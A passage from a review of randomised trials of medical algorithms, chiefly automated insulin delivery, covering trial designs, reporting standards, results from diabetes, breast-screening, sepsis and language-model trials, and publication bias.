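The estimate of θ then depends on comparing clinics with and without the algorithm in the same month, so the fifth month, when every clinic has it, adds little. The model also assumes that the same trend affects every clinic and that the full benefit appears as soon as a clinic switches. If staff take months to learn the system, the standard analysis can be badly wrong. A parallel cluster trial is easier to trust where hospitals will accept one. Each hospital can also alternate between two treatments, as in the vasopressin timing trial in Utah and Idaho.

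### Randomising every decision

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person many times. An app that suggests walks after meals could decide at random, at each meal, whether to send a suggestion, and researchers could compare glucose over the next two hours with and without one. Forty people eating three meals a day for six weeks would provide 5,040 randomisations. Such a trial can show whether suggestions work, whether they work better after dinner than after breakfast, and whether people have stopped responding by the sixth week. These results are useful for tuning an algorithm like the one Hotta and colleagues designed.

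The result is a short-term effect under one mix of giving and withholding suggestions, so it doesn't show what six months of constant use would do. The design also requires each decision's effect to fade before the next decision, or an analysis that allows for the overlap. Insulin algorithms choose a dose every five minutes and each dose acts for hours, so researchers would have to randomise whole days or weeks instead, which would make the trial a crossover with many periods.

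### Trials in ordinary care

A pragmatic trial tests an algorithm under the conditions in which people will use it. It admits nearly everyone who would receive the treatment, lets clinicians work as they normally do, and often uses routine records to measure outcomes. Earlier stages of testing can miss problems that arise in practice. Fosset and colleagues describe a program that detected diabetic eye disease with specialist-level accuracy on stored images but performed poorly in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out. A pragmatic trial counts every patient whose image the program rejected, so it measures the benefit a health service would get.

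Few trials of insulin algorithms can hide who has the algorithm. People know whether their pump is adjusting the dose, and this can change their behaviour:

measured benefit = δ + b_A − b_C

b_A and b_C are the changes in the algorithm and comparator groups that come only from knowing the assignment. If keen users of a new device count carbohydrate more carefully and gain 2 points, and disappointed people in the other group lose 1, a true benefit of 5 points will look like 8. A glucose sensor protects against biased measurement but not against these changes in behavior. Giving both groups the same sensor, training and phone calls helps reduce this bias. A Canadian trial gave its control group the same app without the weekly updates, which came close to hiding from participants which group they were in.

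When some people stop using the system, the estimated benefit depends on the choice of estimand. In the earlier example, a quarter of users gave up early on an algorithm that added 9 points while in use. A treatment-policy estimand includes everyone as randomised, whatever they did later, and gives a benefit of 7.5 points. A hypothetical estimand, for the case where nobody stopped, gives 9 points, but only by assuming that those who stopped would have benefited as much as the others. Trials planned for 9 points but analysed by treatment policy need 44% more people than planned. Researchers also have to keep measuring people who have stopped, which many trials fail to do. Comparing only the people who kept going loses the protection of randomisation, as happened with the heavy users in the 13-week trial.

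Developers may also update the algorithm during the trial. The result is then an average over versions:

measured benefit = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂

The w values are the shares of patient time on each version. If the old version adds 3 points, the new one adds 7 and each has half of the time, the trial will report 5, which is wrong for both versions. The comparison with the control group is still fair, because the trial follows both groups over the same months. Comparing patients before and after the update is unfair because other things may have changed too. Many trials therefore keep the software unchanged. The alternative is a platform trial, which adds each new version as a separate group and compares it with control patients who enrolled over the same period.

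Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials suit AI badly, because a model may be out of date by the time a multi-year trial ends. They propose agreeing beforehand which changes count as minor, testing each new version silently before release, and pausing the algorithm for any patient group in which it goes wrong. This is a good way to manage updates but a weaker reason to avoid randomising, and most of the trial designs they recommend do randomise. A trial of an insulin algorithm can finish in a few months, and a small recalibration is unlikely to reverse its result. Monitoring after release has no comparison group, so, as they acknowledge, it can't show that the algorithm caused an improvement. They would also use simulated patients to plan trials and stress-test updates, but never to produce the main result.

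### Choosing the comparator and the endpoint

Even a well-run trial is of little use if it compares the algorithm with the wrong alternative. Someone who already has a closed-loop insulin system needs to know how the algorithm compares with that system, not with a plain pump. Comparing the algorithm with whatever people use now shows whether a health service should switch. Giving the comparator group the same hardware without the algorithm isolates what the software adds. As in a simulation, the comparator's settings need as much care as the algorithm's.

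Researchers have to name one main outcome before the trial starts. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, an algorithm that does nothing has a 64% chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one. *AI as an intervention* advises justifying every other outcome by its relation to the main one. Time in the target glucose range is a defensible main outcome in type 1 diabetes, where a long trial has tied glucose to complications, but not in intensive care.

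Trials need to test for harm separately from benefit. One workable plan is to show first that time in range is better, and then that time below range is no worse by more than, say, 1 percentage point. If time below range has a standard deviation of 2 points, the second test takes 85 people per group, so a trial with 122 per group can do both. Severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help, are much harder to study. Detecting a fall from 5% of people to 2.5% over six months would take about 1,200 people per group. A typical glucose trial can therefore show that a system doesn't cause many more severe lows, but it can seldom show that the system prevents them.

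### What a trial report has to disclose

Three reporting standards cover these stages. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for small, early studies in real clinical settings, and deals with how the system fits into the work, how clinicians interact with it and how it changed during the study. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the general checklist for trial protocols. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for trial reports. Both lists came from a survey of 103 experts and a meeting of 31, who kept only items that at least 80% of them voted for.

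CONSORT-AI requires a trial report to state which version of the algorithm was used, how staff handled poor or missing input data, what skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and what errors the system made. For an insulin trial, this would include what the pump did when the sensor failed. Meeting these requirements makes a trial easier to judge, but a report can meet them all and still describe a trial with a weak comparator.

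The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced the 2010 version of the general checklist that CONSORT-AI extends, and SPIRIT was also updated in 2025. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) still used CONSORT-AI to check 74 reports of trials of generative AI, nearly all of them language models. Only 17 reports fully met the item on the algorithm's version, and none fully described how the researchers handled poor input. More than 17 may have named their model, because an item counted only if a report answered every question under it. Nine reports cited CONSORT-AI.

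Ko and colleagues argue that the checklist should also be extended to cover the standing instructions that developers give a chatbot and the settings that control how much its answers vary. Without those details, another team can't repeat the trial, and a hospital can't tell whether the chatbot it is about to buy is the one patients used in the trial.

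## What have randomised trials of medical algorithms found?

Automated insulin delivery has probably been tested in more randomised trials than any other kind of algorithm that chooses a treatment. These trials have usually found large gains over people managing their own insulin. Algorithms that advise on doses, or that try to improve an existing automated system, have mostly shown smaller gains, and their trials have been smaller.

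### Closed loops in type 1 diabetes

The trial that did most to establish automated insulin delivery was published in 2019. Seven US centres randomised 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71. For six months, 112 used Control-IQ, a hybrid closed loop from Tandem Diabetes Care, and the other 56 used a pump and a glucose sensor without the algorithm. Control-IQ is based on a system built at the University of Virginia, which also helped develop the UVA/Padova simulator. A US government institute funded the trial, and Tandem supplied the systems.

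Average time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparator group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day. Time below range was 0.9 percentage points lower with Control-IQ, or about 13 minutes a day, and HbA1c was 0.33 percentage points lower. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person using Control-IQ developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

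The researchers had planned for a benefit of 7.5 points, so people gained about 50% more than expected. The gain was also about twice that in a simulation by Fox and colleagues, where adding a conventional controller to meal doses raised virtual patients' median time in range from 71.1% to 76.5%. The algorithms and the patients differ, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't give a true simulation-to-clinic gap. One possible reason for the larger gain in the trial is that real people miscount meals and forget doses, which leaves a closed loop more to correct. Virtual patients on fixed insulin were in range 71% of the time, compared with 59% for real people with a pump and a sensor.

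In March 2019 the trial team also found a software error that a simulation of the dosing equations alone would miss. It could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. The team switched the algorithm off for 33 people for up to four weeks while they prepared a correction. The analysis still counted those weeks, so the 11-point difference includes the effect of the interruption.

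Time in range improved more at night than by day. Between midnight and 6 am, people using Control-IQ were in range 76% of the time and the control group 59%, a difference of 17 points. The daytime difference was 11 points. Rateb, Salah and colleagues (2025), in *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, pooled seven trials of the system and found gains of 19 points at night and 10 by day. The virtual adults used to test the daily adaptation algorithm were in range all night, which left no room for improvement.

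Over the whole day, the pooled gain was 11.8 points and time below range fell by 0.4 points. During the daytime, time below range fell by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The pooled figures need some caution because Rateb and colleagues rated two of the seven trials at high risk of bias, one trial lasted only 48 hours, and the paper reports 624 patients in total but group sizes that add up to 694.

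One of the seven trials followed on from the 2019 study. It randomised 109 people who had been using the closed loop either to keep it or to switch to a pump that only suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. After 13 weeks, time in range had fallen from 70% to 60% among those who switched, and from 71% to 68% among those who kept the closed loop. The adjusted difference was 5.9 percentage points. The benefit largely disappeared when people stopped using the algorithm, so it probably didn't come from habits learned while using it. This is reassuring for crossover trials of closed loops, where lasting habits would shrink the measured benefit.

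Young children gain about as much from automated insulin delivery as adults do. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in children, describes a 13-week trial of Control-IQ in 102 children aged 2 to 5. Time in range rose from 57% to 69% with the system and from 55% to 56% with standard care, an adjusted difference of 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day.

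Manufacturers now want to remove the need for users to announce meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses the first human test of MiniMed Vivera, in which 24 adults went through three consecutive three-week phases, including one with full meal announcements. The early data suggest that the algorithm may keep glucose on target without announcements. Because the phases were consecutive, the test can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of practice with it. It also had too few participants to show whether the system is as safe without meal announcements.

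### Type 2 diabetes and the choice of comparator

People with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin but respond to it poorly, and many eventually need injections. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of closed loops in type 2 diabetes. The trial randomised 319 adults, two to one, to use a version of Control-IQ or continue their existing insulin treatment for 13 weeks. Both groups wore glucose sensors. Tandem funded the trial.

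HbA1c fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with the closed loop and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 0.6 percentage points (0.4 to 0.8). Time in range was 14 percentage points higher with the closed loop, or about three hours and twenty minutes a day. Low glucose was rare in both groups, and one person using the closed loop had a severe low. By the usual rule of thumb, the gain in time in range corresponds to a 0.7-point reduction in HbA1c, close to the 0.6 observed. The match was worse in the 2019 trial, where the expected reduction was 0.55 points and the observed reduction was 0.33.

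The comparison with existing treatment answers a practical question, but it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) reports that 96% of participants had been injecting insulin, so most of the closed-loop group received a pump as well as an algorithm. Most of the extra minor adverse events in that group were episodes of high glucose caused by faults in the pump's tubing and needle. The closed-loop group also gained 2.4 kg, compared with 0.9 kg in the other group, despite using less insulin. A score based only on glucose readings would have missed this weight gain, which matters because type 2 diabetes is closely tied to weight.

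Three smaller crossover trials in type 2 diabetes found gains that were slightly larger in two cases and much larger in one. The table lists these trials, which are taken from a review by Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026), *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*.

| Participants | Comparator | Time in range with the comparator | Gain with the closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168 people, type 1 | Pump and sensor | 59% | 11 points |
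| 102 young children, type 1 | Pump or injections, with sensor | 56% | 12 points |
| 319 adults, type 2 | Existing insulin, with sensor | 52% | 14 points |
| 17 adults, type 2 | Pump and sensor | 61% | 15 points |
| 26 adults on dialysis, type 2 | Usual insulin, sensor readings hidden | 38% | 15 points |
| 28 adults, type 2 | Usual insulin, sensor readings hidden | 32% | 35 points |

In the last two trials, people in the comparator period wore a sensor but could not see its readings, so they had less information than many people with diabetes now have. The 35-point gain in the last trial is more than eight hours a day, but it is the effect of moving from poorly controlled diabetes without visible sensor readings to full automation.

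Pooling trials like these can make the average gain hard to interpret. In *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026) combined 10 randomised trials with 786 people in total and found a gain of 22 points. The trial by Kudva and colleagues, which was much larger than any in the table's last three rows, found a gain of 14 points. A person who already has a sensor can probably expect a gain closer to 14.

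Studies without a comparator are harder still to interpret. In one that Kitsios and Trakatelli describe, 305 adults with type 2 diabetes switched to another closed loop, Omnipod 5, for 13 weeks. Their HbA1c fell by 0.8 points and their time in range rose from 45% to 66%. Some of this improvement might have occurred without the device, since HbA1c also fell by 0.3 points in the comparator group of the 319-person trial. Without that group, the trial would have overestimated the closed loop's benefit by half, as a fall of 0.9 points instead of 0.6.

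None of these trials followed patients long enough to count complications. In *Are automated insulin delivery devices useful*, Post makes this point about the 319-person trial but calls its glucose results impressive.

### Software that advises on doses

Other programs recommend changes to insulin settings or doses and leave a person to carry them out. DreaMed Advisor, one of the first to be tested in a sizeable randomised trial, suggests new pump settings from a patient's glucose and insulin records. NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020) describes a six-month trial in 108 people with type 1 diabetes aged 10 to 21. Half had their settings adjusted every three weeks on the program's recommendations, and half on those of doctors at specialist centres. The Helmsley Charitable Trust funded the study through DreaMed Diabetes, which makes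 the program.

Time in range was 50.2% with the program and 51.6% with specialist doctors, and the program met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. The reported p-value was below 0.0000001, mostly because the non-inferiority margin was generous. With a margin of 5 points and a standard deviation of about 11, a simple comparison would have given a p-value of about 0.05. Time in range in both groups was also well below the 70% that Battelino and colleagues recommend.

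The consortium also reports that HbA1c fell significantly with the program (by 0.32 points) and not significantly with doctors (by 0.19). The difference between the two falls is 0.13 points, and the published intervals imply a range of roughly −0.25 to 0.5 around it, so these results don't show that the program did better.

Simulation studies in the same age group look more promising. Yousif, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, list the trial beside a reinforcement learning program that chooses meal doses. That program raised time in range from 54.9% to 61.6% in virtual adolescents, but it was compared with a standard formula, not with specialists adjusting doses every three weeks as in the trial. A program can beat the formula in simulation and still do no better than a specialist in practice.

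*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* presents RL-DITR, a reinforcement learning system that learned to adjust insulin doses for hospital patients by interacting with a model of the patient. Its developers moved from simulation to patient records and then to a ward. On inpatients, its doses differed from the reference doses by an average of 1.18 units, and it did better than junior and mid-level doctors. Sixteen patients then received its doses. Their average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had severe hypoglycaemia.

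That small trial had no control group, and patients admitted to hospital for high glucose usually improve. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, tested a hospital dosing system in 149 patients with type 2 diabetes. The system went through similar stages of development and may be a version of the same algorithm. Three senior endocrinologists set the doses in the comparator group. Patients in that group arrived with an average HbA1c of 9.0%, which corresponds to a glucose of about 212 mg/dL, but their glucose averaged 144 mg/dL during the five days of treatment. Good hospital care alone could therefore produce a fall like the one in the 16-patient study.

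Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), and the whole interval was above the non-inferiority margin of −6 that the team had set in advance. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was almost the same (3.3% and 3.1%), and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations, so the trial measured something close to the algorithm alone. A ward where doctors rejected half of the advice could get a different result. The trial also had less statistical power than planned, because Ying and colleagues assumed that time in range would have a standard deviation of 12 points and it was above 16. If the two treatments had been exactly equal, this would have cut the chance of showing non-inferiority from 80% to about 58%. The trial still showed it, partly because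 the system happened to score slightly higher than the doctors.

The evidence is thinner for people at home, where nobody serves standard meals or checks each dose. UVA Health's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a trial in which 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks. One group followed weekly advice from an algorithm that analysed two weeks of sensor data, and the other adjusted doses by checking their own glucose. Time in the target glucose range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it. The gain was 16 points larger with the algorithm, or nearly four hours a day. The trial can't separate the effect of seeing sensor readings from that of the weekly advice. Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin used, funded the trial.

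*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes*, a review, mentions a 32-person randomised trial of a voice-based conversational program that adjusted long-acting insulin doses at home for adults with type 2 diabetes. Those with the program typically reached their best dose in 15 days, while most of the others had not reached theirs after eight weeks. The program applied dosing rules that doctors had chosen, so it probably succeeded by asking people about their glucose every day rather than by discovering better doses.

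### How little randomised evidence exists for learned dosing

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials of insulin systems that learn or adapt, found in a search up to July 2026. It concludes that the systems are safe and can match conventional care, but warns that the trials were small, short and very different from one another.

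One of the seven trials, with six participants, tested a University of Virginia closed loop that needs no meal entries, in which a small neural network replaced the original control algorithm. The network needed 11 kilobytes of storage instead of about 3,500, and 99% of its doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's. Time in range was 67.7% without meal entries. The network only imitates an algorithm that engineers had designed, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a learned policy can find better doses. Even if none of the six participants had a severe low, the true risk could be as high as 39%.

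The Virginia group is also testing dosing modules that reinforcement learning did shape, including the meal-dose module in the study of 16 adults with hotel sessions. A larger trial, with 50 people, is registered. Neither appears to have reported results, so it is still unknown whether a policy trained on virtual patients improves meal dosing in real ones.

### Digital twins in trials

Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia used a simulator as part of the treatment. Their 2025 trial enrolled 72 people with type 1 diabetes who were on automated insulin delivery. The system created a digital twin of each person and, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, recalculated the person's settings every two weeks. Users could also test changes on the twin before making them. UVA Health's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes* gives the example of changing the insulin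 the pump releases overnight.

The two groups in the trial received the same interventions in a different order. During one part of the six months, participants saw standard graphs and statistics about their own glucose, and during another they used the twin. With the twin, time in range rose from 72% to 77%, about 72 more minutes a day, and HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The graphs and statistics gave no benefit beyond that of automated delivery alone.

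Five points is a good result for people who already had a closed loop and were above the 70% target. It is also more than the 2 points in the 13-week trial of weekly settings adaptation. The twin relies on replay simulation, which had matched average time in range well in an earlier test, and the trial suggests that the match is good enough to choose better settings. UVA Health's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) credits the partnership between user and machine, but the trial tested the fortnightly adjustments and letting people experiment together, so it can't separate their effects. Adding a group that received the adjustments without access to the twin would have made that possible.

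A second trial of a digital twin, *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (Wang, Faruqui and colleagues, 2026), tested daily text messages about food and walking in people with type 2 diabetes. A neural network predicted each person's weight and glucose for the next day, another program used it to write the messages, and a nurse checked every one. At least 80% of the predictions were clinically accurate, but glucose did not change significantly in the people who received the messages. They lost 5.9 pounds, compared with 3.6 in the comparator group.

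The researchers chose the study's 19 participants because they had complete records for both the baseline and the intervention months. If the team excluded people who stopped recording during the intervention, the two groups may no longer have been alike, because people who drop out of a diet programme are often those it isn't helping.

### Screening, sepsis and language models

The largest randomised trial of medical AI so far is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It randomised about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones.

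Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit, and the trial's main outcome was instead the number of cancers that women discovered between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. These were 12% less common with AI, at about 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76.

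The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Even with 106,000 participants, there were only about 175 of these cancers. The upper limit was within the trial's planned non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the result supports the claim that AI lets radiologists do much less reading without missing more dangerous cancers. It doesn't yet show that fewer women die.

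Researchers in Saudi Arabia randomised the order in which 45 hospital wards started using an electronic sepsis screen, a stepped-wedge design that covered about 60,000 patients from 2019 to 2021. The screen ran without alerting staff until a ward's turn came. It then alerted them when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. After adjustment, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on (relative risk 0.85, confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

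The rule behind the alert is simple enough to apply by hand. The Epic Sepsis Model uses far more data, yet no trial of similar size has shown that it saves lives. The benefit seems to have come from staff acting on the alerts, since they ordered more blood tests and gave fluids more often after one. The result depends on how well the analysis separated the screen's effect from other changes over those two years, which included the first waves of covid-19. A parallel trial of wards with and without the screen would have been less exposed to that problem.

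Language models have reached trials faster than most medical software, but these trials often use written cases instead of patients. In a 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues randomised 92 doctors to work through five cases with either GPT-4 and their usual resources or their usual resources alone. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on a marking scheme for treatment decisions (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it. Random assignment makes the comparison between the doctors fair, but the patients were simulated, so the trial can't show that using GPT-4 would improve patients' outcomes.

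Penda Health and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without a language-model assistant over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The assistant checked the clinician's notes in the background and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the assistant. The share of patients who later said they felt no better was 3.8% with the assistant and 4.3% without, a difference consistent with chance. The reviewers judged the visits from written records, so some of the reduction in errors may come from fuller notes. Still, the assistant did better than the chatbots in Bean's study, perhaps because a clinician had already collected the information it needed.

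### Why most published trials are positive

A 2024 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* collected 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice. In 70 of them (81%), the main result favoured the AI or met the trial's goal. Fifty-four trials (63%) took place at a single centre, and in just over half the main outcome was how well the AI helped doctors with detection or diagnosis. Relatively few measured whether patients lived longer or felt better.

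An 81% success rate is unlikely to hold for all AI tools. If every trial had 90% power, about 90% of the algorithms would have to work for 81% of trials to succeed. The rate is high partly because developers mostly pay to test their best candidates, and partly because some trials only had to show that the AI was no worse than the control.

Unpublished trials could explain much of the rest. If 60% of all completed trials favour the algorithm, and researchers publish all of these but only 35% of the others, 81% of the published trials will be positive. Reviewers can look for selective publication by checking whether small trials report larger effects than big ones, but this check needs at least about ten similar trials. Rateb and colleagues had seven trials of Control-IQ and Rodrigues and colleagues had seven of learned insulin systems, so neither review could use it.

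Trials of diabetes devices usually find small or non-significant changes in questionnaires about wellbeing, even when glucose improves a lot, according to Ehrmann, Litterbach and colleagues (2026) in *From narratives to numbers and back*. They add that recent papers often put these results in supplements. In the 319-person trial, most of the questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Ehrmann and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires partly explain the small changes, because they ask people to sum up weeks of experience in a single score. The alarms and maintenance that come with a pump and a sensor may also offset some of the relief.

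The hospital trials TGC-fast and DOLPHIN tested whether dosing software improved outcomes such as time in intensive care, and neither found a benefit. If more AI trials measured such outcomes, the 81% success rate would probably fall.

### Did the benefits last in ordinary care?

On average, closed loops seem to control glucose about as well outside trials as in them. In the sensor records of more than 9,000 Control-IQ users in the United States, median time in range rose from about 64% before they started using the algorithm to about 74% afterwards, and stayed there for a year. The 10-point gain is close to the 11 points in the 2019 trial. Kitsios and Trakatelli report that time in range rose from 69.9% to 78.0% among the 378 users with type 2 diabetes.

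These figures include only people with a full year of records on the system, so they leave out anyone who stopped using it during the year and probably overstate the average gain. The authors also helped to develop the algorithm, so they had a stake in the result.

People who start with poor control can improve much more. When the English health service gave closed loops to several hundred adults whose HbA1c had stayed high on a pump, their average time in range rose from about 34% to 62% within months, and their HbA1c fell by about 1.7 percentage points. People chosen because their glucose is high are likely to improve somewhat even without treatment, but a rise of nearly seven hours a day is probably too large to be due to chance alone, especially in people who had struggled for years.

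Registry data from ordinary care have revealed differences in rare harms that the trials could not. Rateb and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 1.48 for diabetic ketoacidosis with Control-IQ, but the interval, from 0.23 to 9.55, is compatible with a large reduction or a ninefold increase. A registry study published in 2025 followed nearly 14,000 young people with type 1 diabetes, mostly in Germany. Ketoacidosis occurred at about 1.7 cases per 100 person-years with closed loops and 1.0 with ordinary pumps, while the rates of coma from low glucose were about 0.6 and 0.9 respectively.

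The young people were not randomised, so those on closed loops may have differed in ways that raised their risk. Loose or blocked tubes are still a plausible cause, because a user who trusts the system may notice the problem late. Simulating more patients would not have revealed this risk, because the simulator leaves out such faults. In a trial of 168 people, about one or two cases would be expected.
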